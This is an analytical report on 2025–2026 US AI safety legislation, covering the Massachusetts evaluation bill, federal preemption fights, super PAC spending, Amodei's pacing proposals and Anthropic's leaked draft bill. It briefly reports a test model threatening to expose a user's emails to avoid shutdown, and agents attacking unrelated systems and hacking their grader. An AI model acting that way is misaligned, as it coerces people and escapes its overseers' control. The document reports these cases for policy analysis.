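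The developer would choose the evaluator and, unless the state arranged other funding, pay it. The amendment forbids the developer from tying payment to the result and requires the evaluator to disclose its funding and its other work for the company. These rules help, but an evaluator may still hope to be hired again in four months. The committee draft would also have barred an evaluator's staff for a year from taking a job with the developer, but Rush's amendment has no such rule.

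Enforcement is another weak point. Under the committee draft, developers could be fined for failing to conduct an evaluation, and the attorney general could ask a court to order compliance. The Senate's base text provides only for fines, and neither it nor Rush's amendment includes a missed evaluation among the violations that carry them. The attorney general could perhaps argue that a developer with no evaluation had failed to publish a required document, but the legislature could easily settle the matter by restoring the committee draft's wording.

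The evaluation duty would begin as early as 1 January 2027, but the attorney general would have a year from the act's effective date to publish standards for evaluators. The first evaluators might therefore work without official standards, which makes TechNet's objection about subjective judgements more serious here than in Illinois.

Anthropic has campaigned for the bill. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the company called it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Anthropic also paid for a poll of 1,264 voters, which the MassINC Polling Group published as *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026). A poll commissioned by a supporter is weak evidence of public opinion, but paying for it shows that Anthropic did more than endorse the bill. Safety groups also support the bill.

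OpenAI and Google are on the other side, as The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* report. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, told Ryan that Illinois's audits were like a yearly car inspection, while the Massachusetts evaluations would be like taking the engine apart and rebuilding it every few months. OpenAI also warned that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect the public. The bill's text only modestly supports this warning, since a developer would not have to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model. But the evaluations would occupy some of its safety staff, and a company might delay a release if it feared a bad result.

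The bill may not become law. The House voted 148 to 2 for a version of the economic development bill without any rules on frontier AI, according to Mendelsohn (2026) in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. Six legislators, including Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions, have been negotiating a compromise since 30 July. In early December the House's lead negotiator, Aaron Michlewitz, said legislators might not finish all 12 of the bills then in negotiation. If the two chambers do not agree by 5 January 2027, the bill dies. Governor Maura Healey, who did not include the AI rules in her own proposal, could also veto the AI section and sign the rest, according to MAPC's *Senate Economic Development Bond Bill Summary (S.3228)* (2026).

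### Whether weak laws led to stronger ones

Supporters of this gradual approach can point to its speed. In September 2025, California required disclosure but not audits. Within ten months, Illinois had required audits and the Massachusetts Senate had voted for evaluations. Shakeel Hashim argues in Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* that each state law raises the standard any national law will have to meet. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which worked on the California, New York and Illinois laws, told Hashim that safety advocates "have a stronger hand to play when stronger laws are on the books".

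The texts show one way an early law makes later ones easier. Illinois and Massachusetts took most of their definitions, thresholds and duties from California, so legislators who wanted audits or evaluations did not have to argue again about which companies to cover or what counts as a catastrophe. Rush could add both with a single amendment. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from a conservative think tank, also describes mandatory transparency as the right place to start.

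New York is the best evidence against this view. Its legislature had passed a stronger bill than California's, and SB 53 then became a reason to weaken New York's bill. OpenAI has since used the Illinois law in the same way, arguing that Massachusetts should match it. Lehane calls this strategy "reverse federalism", in which states copy one another until their laws amount to a national standard. An early law can therefore hold later ones back as well as help them. Still, the standard that OpenAI asks other states to match has risen, from disclosure in 2025 to yearly audits in 2026.

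The sequence of state laws also looks less impressive if it starts with SB 1047 in 2024. The final version of that bill would have required yearly audits from 2026, two years before Illinois will, and a duty of reasonable care that no state has enacted since. By October 2026 California was again among the governments that wanted mandatory audits, according to CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), a year after Wiener's SB 53 had lost them. The Massachusetts evaluations would be more frequent than anything in SB 1047, but a developer that received a terrible report could still release its model. A speaker quoted in GBH's *Most Mass voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) supported independent experts but thought that some official must eventually have the power to "intervene to block unsafe behavior", which no state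 bill provided.

Even if the laws are getting stronger, the earlier ones may not be the cause. Anthropic attributed its change of position to more capable models, and legislators may have responded to the same developments. If so, Illinois might have required audits in 2026 without SB 53, although its legislators would have had to write more of the bill themselves.

Critics of Anthropic offer the simpler explanation that it supports laws requiring what it already does. This is clearly true of SB 53, which Anthropic said would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. Such a law requires little change from Anthropic and may burden a less careful rival.

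The explanation fits Massachusetts less well. Anthropic's voluntary safety policy has promised regular risk reports since early 2026, with outside review in some cases, so part of the bill would again turn its own practice into law. But Anthropic can change that policy at will and choose which reports outsiders review. The bill would require it to give evaluators access to its most capable models at least three times a year and let them publish their disagreements with it. OpenAI and Google evidently consider that a real burden. Anthropic is probably better prepared for it than they are, so its support does not prove that it would accept a law that hurt it more than its rivals. A bill that let officials stop the release of a Claude model would be a harder test of its willingness to be regulated.

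## Federal preemption and the shared campaign against a ban on state laws

Congress could override all of these state laws with a single statute, and since 2025 Republican leaders and much of the AI industry have urged it to do so. Anthropic and the safety groups have both opposed these attempts.

### Floors and ceilings

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, can be express or implied. It is express when Congress writes into a statute what states may no longer do. If a statute does not mention state laws, courts may still find that it preempts some of them, either because a company could not obey both laws, because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve, or because Congress meant to regulate the whole field alone.

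Suppose Congress required AI developers only to publish safety plans, and Illinois also required yearly audits. If the federal law were a floor, Illinois could keep its audit rule, but no state could excuse a developer from publishing a plan. If it were a ceiling, Illinois could not enforce its audit rule. If Congress did not specify which, a developer could sue Illinois and argue that Congress had left audits out on purpose. Illinois would probably have the better case, since a developer can easily do both.

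A moratorium is the most extreme form of ceiling preemption, because it stops states from enforcing their own rules without replacing them with a federal rule.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass a tax and spending bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Republicans used a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority instead of 60 votes. Everything in such a bill has to concern federal money, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on broadband grants.

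On 5 June, Amodei published an essay against the moratorium in the New York Times. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* recounts that the essay described a test in which Anthropic's newest model threatened to expose a user's private emails unless the operator cancelled a plan to shut it down. Amodei compared such tests to wind tunnel trials, which find an aircraft's defects before anyone flies in it. He argued that AI was changing too fast for a ten-year freeze, which could leave the technology without oversight. He suggested that states pass narrow disclosure rules that would give way to a national standard once Congress adopted one.

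Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Future of Life Institute all campaigned against the moratorium. Their most useful allies had other concerns, such as children's safety online and fraud. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn, whose state, Tennessee, protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year compromise with Cruz and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

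Anthropic probably had a small part in this result. Amodei's essay made it harder to claim that the whole industry wanted the moratorium, but Republican senators had more reason to listen to their own governors than to an AI company in San Francisco.

### Later attempts

By November 2025 Republicans in Congress were promoting preemption again (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but party leaders dropped the idea in early December.

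President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some of their broadband funding. The order could not preempt state laws by itself, because only Congress, or an agency using powers granted by Congress, can do that. California's SB 53 took effect three weeks later as planned.

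In the next attempt at preemption, in May 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, offered mandatory transparency in exchange for a moratorium on state AI laws, according to Transformer. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project responded that safety advocates would not accept "a weak deal on federal preemption". On 4 June Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that went further. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the leading labs twice a year.

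House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The Illinois House had passed its audit bill eight days before the draft appeared. This fits the argument that strong state laws force supporters of preemption to concede more, but Obernolte and Trahan must have written much of their 269-page draft before the Illinois vote. By September lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI, though McDaniel (2026) warned in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that the process might be slow.

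### What Anthropic would accept in exchange

People who disagree about almost everything else in AI policy can oppose a moratorium that blocks state laws without replacing them with federal rules. The alliance is therefore good evidence that Anthropic prefers state rules to no rules, but weak evidence about which federal law Anthropic would accept in their place.

The first point has some merit, because Anthropic, like any company with customers in every state, would find a single set of rules convenient, and its position has hurt it politically. Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races* that by October 2026 Trump's allies had begun a new campaign against Anthropic and safety advocates with EA ties.

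Anthropic's terms for accepting federal preemption have become more demanding over time. If Congress had adopted the disclosure standard from Amodei's 2025 essay and barred states from exceeding it, Illinois could not have required the audits that Anthropic supported a year later. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) backed a campaign against preemption "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards", but did not say what they had to be stronger than. If it meant California's law, a federal law with slightly better disclosure rules might have been enough. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked later, contains a preemption clause.

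The advocates also disagree about what they would accept in exchange for preemption. Wisor's objection to a weak deal implies that he might accept a strong one, while others want federal minimum standards that states can exceed. The Obernolte–Trahan draft made the choice difficult. It was stronger than any state law on audits, which it would have required more often than Illinois does, but its freeze would probably have blocked the independent evaluations that the Massachusetts Senate approved in July. A three-year freeze is much shorter than a ten-year one, but three years is still a long time in AI, given that GPT-4 was less than three months old three years before the draft appeared.

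### The campaign money

After the moratorium failed, both sides prepared for the 2026 congressional elections. Most of their money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, the industry's main super PAC, began in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who together gave another $25 million. Curi reports that Brockman withdrew a planned second $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI.

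Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported that Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million on the elections. NOTUS reported that the group said it and its affiliates had raised the same amount in 2025. Federal filings for the super PAC showed only $50.8 million, according to Bloomberg's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The larger figure includes nonprofits, which do not have to file the same reports, and may include pledges.

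Two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded the rival network, Public First, in 2025. Carson was also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation. Public First's nonprofit, Public First Action, campaigns on AI policy and works with super PACs that support candidates from both parties.

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and again in July. Bloomberg described the first gift in a headline as money for candidates, but Anthropic (2026) stated in July that the group could not use either gift to influence an election. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that supports AI regulation, according to Baeza Garcia (2026).

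Anthropic's gifts can increase Public First Action's election spending despite the restriction on them. If Anthropic pays for the group's educational work, the group can spend more of its other money on elections. A larger education budget also raises the amount it can legally spend on elections, because tax law does not allow elections to be the main activity of this type of nonprofit. Lawyers commonly take this to mean that elections must make up less than half of its spending.

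### The 2026 elections

Supporters of regulation outspent the industry. AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by 6 November, including $44.4 million from committees that favour regulation, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) cites a different tracker that put the total at $79 million. Leading the Future had more than $20 million left.

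The table shows some of the races in which the two networks spent money.

| Race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic primary, New York's 12th District | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| Senate, South Carolina | Leading the Future and a linked group: $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican | Graham lost |
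| House, Montana's 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint, a Republican | Flint lost |
| House, Florida's 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat. Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer, a Republican | Moskowitz won |
| Senate, Nebraska | Public First: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts, a Republican | Ricketts won |

Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, was the main target of Leading the Future's campaign. His defeat might have frightened other legislators away from AI regulation, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that the money spent on Bores's behalf had made Leading the Future look much less threatening. Bores still lost, although that money was almost twice what Leading the Future spent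 against him.

In November the Democrats Public First backed won, and most of the Republicans it backed lost. The winners included Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, who will take over the San Francisco seat of Nancy Pelosi, who opposed SB 1047. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

The results do not show that its spending worked. Democrats won control of Congress and took more than 40 House seats from Republicans, so most of the Democrats it backed might have won anyway. If voters had been rewarding support for AI regulation regardless of party, more of the Republicans it backed should have won too. Even *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, describes AI's effect on the congressional races as unclear. Some legislators had feared that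 the industry's money would make support for regulation politically fatal, and the clearest lesson is that it did not. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Whether the advocates now depend on Anthropic

Some people who want stronger laws worry about the source of this money. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic among the AI companies, executives and investors that gave over $180 million to groups seeking to elect candidates who would advance the donors' preferred policies. A group that relies on Anthropic may hesitate to oppose a federal bill that Anthropic likes, and may campaign for a narrower set of laws. When Anthropic announced its first gift, it listed transparency, a federal framework, export controls on chips, and targeted rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks as priorities, but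 not licensing or strict liability.

The advocates can reply that Anthropic is far from their only source of money. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and only a quarter of that came from Anthropic. With the second gift, the company's share was at most about 40%. Other groups have their own donors. Guardrails Alliance, backed by tech workers and teachers' unions, raised $11.7 million. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor active in New York's EA community, told Curi that he started giving to keep Leading the Future from frightening politicians into silence.

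Public First's choice of candidates is also some evidence that it is independent of Anthropic. It spent more on Bores than on anyone else in the table, although Anthropic's Jack Clark had publicly criticised his bill. It also supported Wiener, whose SB 1047 Anthropic had worked to narrow. But Anthropic later supported laws by both men, so backing them did not put Public First in open conflict with the company.

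Losing a 40% share of its funding would still hurt Public First Action. Outsiders also cannot tell how independent the remaining 60% is, because the group does not publish a list of its donors. Carson has said that they include employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but some of the others may own Anthropic stock.

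## Anthropic's 2026 proposals for mandatory testing and a slower pace

Anthropic changed its policy proposals while the two campaign networks were spending money. In June 2026 it called for mandatory outside testing of the most capable models and for the government to have the power to block dangerous ones. By the end of November, Dario Amodei also wanted a legal limit on how quickly companies may use one AI model to build the next. Both proposals go well beyond the disclosure law Anthropic wanted in 2025, but neither is the pause some safety advocates want.

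### Why Anthropic moved beyond disclosure

Amodei gave his reasons in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He still thinks disclosure was the right place to start, as a way to collect evidence while it was unclear what form the danger would take.

By June 2026 Amodei thought there was enough evidence of danger to justify mandatory testing. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, and he thought biological dangers might soon follow. He now compared frontier models to aircraft, whose designs the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify before airlines can carry passengers in them. He argued that the government should block or reverse the release of any model that failed to meet high safety standards.

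The timing fits Amodei's view in August 2024 that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years. The reasoning is harder to square with Anthropic's main objection to SB 1047, which was that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. In its Advanced AI Framework, published with the essay, Anthropic (2026) still calls the evaluation of frontier AI a young discipline and concedes that there is no mature supply of independent evaluators. The danger seems to have grown faster than the science of measuring it. Anthropic has therefore moved towards a view that many advocates already held in 2024, that governments may have to act before the science is settled.

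### The Advanced AI Framework

The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in the four state measures, and even GPT-4 would exceed it. The financial tests would probably determine who has to comply, since few companies that large train general-purpose models with less computing power.

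Developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The list adds deliberate cyberattacks, an obvious gap in Anthropic's 2025 outline, but leaves a new gap by dropping chemical weapons. Acme, the imaginary developer whose chemistry model helped a group make a nerve agent, would not have to test for that danger.

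Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to start using an independent evaluator. The evaluator would have much the same access and duty to publish a review as under the bill that the Massachusetts Senate passed the following month. Anthropic also suggests ways to stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator, such as official ratings and random assignment in high-stakes cases, whereas the Massachusetts bill would let the developer choose.

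Anthropic is less definite about what should happen after a bad review. It writes that there should "ultimately" be a way to "block or deter" the deployment of dangerous models, and gives legislators several options. An agency might fine the developer, forbid it to release more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Legislators could require the agency to go to court first. They could also let it act only on specific failings, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, rather than on its own assessment of the danger.

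Under this proposal, unlike under the FAA's rules, a developer would not need approval before releasing a model. The word "deter" also allows for a law that relies on fines alone. But Anthropic wants fines to rise with repeated violations and with a company's worldwide revenue, which would make them harder for a large developer to ignore than California's $1 million maximum.

The framework also proposes that Congress override state law only if it enacts a regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and only for the functions that the federal law takes over, such as testing models or licensing evaluators. States would keep their other AI laws, and a company that followed the federal rules could still face lawsuits. This is much clearer than the unspecified "stronger safeguards" that Anthropic had asked for in February. But because the framework lists several options for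 the power to block a model, people could still argue about whether a particular federal bill was strong enough.

### From binding rules to a slower pace

Amodei (2026) next called on companies, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, to improve their models more slowly. Two developments had persuaded him. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building new AI. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

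The essay appeared on 12 September, when the subject was already in the news. Four days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, in a post, of "gambling with our lives". The post had 172 million views when Mok (2026) reproduced it in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*.

Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would admit outside evaluators, democratic countries would coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones as far as possible. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting, and that he had seen little point in a pause when others proposed one in 2023. He thought models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, and that studying them would have been like studying human psychology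 through experiments on bacteria. He thought current models were informative enough that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

### The five principles of November

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

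Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as when they released it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.

Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test the models for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes a further category, "other key national security risks", which is broad enough to cover chemical weapons again. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block its release, internal use or training. The June framework had included ways to stop deployment but not training.

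Amodei wants such decisions to follow a defined administrative process. In his December post on X, which 凤凰网 translated, he argues that this can be stricter than it sounds, because an agency that can block any model at will does not have to be rigorous and may approve too much, while one that must justify its decisions in court tends to be more careful. This is plausible, but Amodei gives no example of such an agency, and a court process would also give a wealthy developer more chances to delay a decision.

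Embedded evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. They would assess whether its precautions were adequate and worked as the company described. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. A visiting auditor mostly sees what a company has prepared, so an evaluator who is there every day is more likely to notice that staff have skipped a test. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

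The fifth principle would let the law moderate progress across the whole industry. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes capability thresholds that a company could not cross, in training or deployment, without matching improvements in safety and security. Somebody would have to decide whether the improvements matched, a difficulty that licensing shares. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research, which officials could at least measure.

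### Fourteen days against 60 to 90

Amodei's most original idea is the speed limit, a legally required waiting period before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could make it much longer. He wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, which would happen without any human involvement or understanding. He does not object to AI companies using models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data, as they have for years.

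Anthropic has announced that it will try a 14-day wait itself, during which its staff may still use the new model for safety and security work.

The legal wait would have the most effect when self-improvement was fastest. If a lab finished a much better model every four months and used each one to help build the next, a 14-day wait would mean its researchers had to use the previous model about 12% of the time. A wait of 60 to 90 days would raise that to between half and three-quarters of the time. If the lab finished a model every two months, a 14-day wait would take up less than a quarter of each cycle, while a 60-day wait would keep its researchers a full generation behind.

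Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, used a forecasting model to estimate that a 60 to 90 day wait from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, so they are more useful for comparing the two waits than for predicting dates.

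Lifland also says it is generous to assume that the wait would apply to every small improvement. Amodei would apply it only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company might therefore make a series of modest upgrades and never have to wait, unless the law compared each one with an older model.

Competition probably explains why Anthropic's own wait is so short. Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so one that waited 90 days alone could lose its lead, while a law would delay its rivals too. This is a good argument for a law, but it also makes the 14-day wait weak evidence of how much delay Anthropic would accept. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, so investors apparently did not expect much harm.

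Anthropic also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Lifland used a model to estimate that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. However, Amodei said the delay was meant to gain time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, which the estimate does not measure. Parekh adds that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work and has paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic could drop them.

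### How close Anthropic has come to the advocates of 2024

The table compares the November principles with what safety advocates wanted in 2024. The advocates disagreed among themselves, so each row names the bill or group concerned.

| What advocates wanted in 2024 | Anthropic's position in late 2026 | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|
| State action against poor precautions before any harm (SB 1047) | The government could block a dangerous model | Largely |
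| No training while an unreasonable risk remains (SB 1047 as introduced) | The government could block training | Largely |
| Yearly independent audits (SB 1047) | Mandatory outside tests and embedded evaluators | Yes, and Anthropic goes further |
| A new state agency for frontier models (SB 1047 as introduced) | A government agency with substantial powers | Largely, though Anthropic has the federal government mainly in mind |
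| Permits before training and release (Center for AI Policy) | No general permit, though capability thresholds could work like one | In part |
| Strict liability (Center for AI Policy) | Liability for failing to take reasonable care | No |
| An international pause (PauseAI) | Slower progress without a pause | No |

Anthropic asked the California legislature to remove or narrow several of these provisions in 2024, so its position has changed considerably. But the advocates had a bill that the governor could have signed. Amodei calls his own proposal an early outline, and a company can easily endorse a principle and still object to the clause that would put it into law.

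Amodei says Anthropic was the first large AI company to support testing and audits backed by a power to block releases, and that nobody pressed it to do so. The claim to be first is doubtful, since OpenAI argued for licensing in 2023.

Amodei wants to keep existing liability law and add regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that complying with an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. This would preserve the claims that injured people already have, but it would not create the strict liability that Gabriel Weil and some other advocates want.

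Amodei's terms for a federal law also became stricter. In June Anthropic would have accepted a ceiling on some state rules in exchange for a strong enough federal law. In November Amodei wrote that any federal bill should "primarily be a floor" and that states should be free to go further "in most areas". This wording still allows a limited ceiling.

### The disagreement over a pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing on its own if necessary. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic would stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that the risk depends on what every developer does. PC Gamer quotes the company's reasoning that if one developer paused alone,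 "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

In June Anthropic said it would favour a joint pause if several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reports that the participants would have to include companies in the United States and China, and that everyone would need a way to verify that the rules were being followed. CNA's headline makes the statement sound less conditional than it was.

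By November Amodei was calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits and that it can be built safely. Anthropic would stop, he said, if it came to believe otherwise. A week later he said that a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, but he doubted that such an agreement would last, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*. The November statement makes no exception for a joint pause, so it is hard to reconcile with the other two. Amodei was probably thinking mainly of a pause by American companies alone.

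Lifland argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious about negotiating an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume work, but as slowly as they could without losing.

The two mainly disagree about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. Amodei hopes that an extra year or two would make a large difference. Lifland expects it to take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and concludes that no purely American slowdown could reduce the risk enough. If Lifland is right, the risk could remain too high even if Congress adopted all five principles.

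Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so even his shorter estimate for a slowdown, a year or two, would use it up unless China slowed down as well. He would try to hold China back by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off its remote access to data centres and preventing the theft of American models.

Those measures could make an agreement with China less likely. China's commerce ministry criticised Amodei's plan after the September essay, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI as 'Cold War'* (2026) describes an editorial in a state-backed newspaper that called the essay a "Cold War playbook". We would expect such statements from a government facing export controls, and they do not prove that it would refuse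 to negotiate. The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But Lifland's plan is also a gamble, because nobody knows whether China would respond to an American pause by slowing down or by catching up.

### Reactions

Safety writers supported much of the November essay but doubted it was enough. Lifland backed the first three principles and called the waiting period promising but too short. Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei on liability and state law but called even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". Amodei hopes a responsible company at the frontier will pull its rivals towards better practices, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks the influence on rivals doesn't justify the faster pace, particularly since Amodei also says a company can set an example without being first.

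Others distrust Anthropic itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but asks why the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when it proposed a slowdown. Scientific American makes a similar point about the June statement on a pause, which came days after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. A leading company could well gain from a slowdown that kept its rivals behind. The November principles partly answer Karpf, because they would give the decisions to governments and licensed evaluators, and Amodei now writes that "no one should trust self-regulation" as a complete solution.

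Elon Musk and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft welcomed the September essay within hours. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed, and according to Parekh, Washington called it a hoax. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), a post for the conservative magazine National Review, describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" for Amodei's proposals. That may be a fair description of Republican opinion, but it is too sweeping overall, because the safety writers supported much of the second essay.

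Democrats will control Congress from January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Two professors who spoke to Stanton disagreed about what will follow. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought Republicans might cooperate on AI safety because they had seen the consequences of their inaction. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expected the Trump administration to veto anything Congress passed, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers.

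## Anthropic's leaked 2026 draft bill and the power to block a model

Anthropic's proposals of June 2026 left open how the government would block a dangerous model. A draft bill that the company was confidentially showing to members of Congress specified how. Politico obtained the text and published it on 16 October, between Amodei's two essays on pacing. The draft angered many safety advocates, who thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was.

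Anthropic confirmed that the draft was genuine. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a spokesperson told Politico that it represented the proposals in the company's Advanced AI Framework and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

### What developers and evaluators would have to do

The draft's basic duties resemble those in California's SB 53. Developers would have to write a safety plan, publish reports on their models, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department within 15 days, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026).

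Outside evaluators would also examine each developer and its frontier models periodically. The evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department, but they could certify themselves, as Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The department could not set standards for them. A developer could pay its own evaluator, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

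An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk", meaning an imminent danger of a kind listed in the draft, would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. An evaluator that found such a risk in the first week of a two-month assessment could therefore apparently wait until the end to report it.

### How the government could block a model

The Commerce Department could seek to block a model's release or use only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The risk would also have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

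Even then, the department could not order the developer to stop. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the department would have to present its evidence to a federal judge in the District of Columbia. It would also need to make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings.

The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. When a court reviews a federal agency's technical decision, it normally asks whether the decision was reasonable, and it may uphold one that the judge would not have made. Under the draft, the judge would have to decide personally how dangerous the model was and consider the harm that a block would do to the developer, its users and the public.

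Under the draft, no other federal agency or official could suspend a model. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child safety or civil rights laws. Hashim adds that the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

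### The FRONTIER Act

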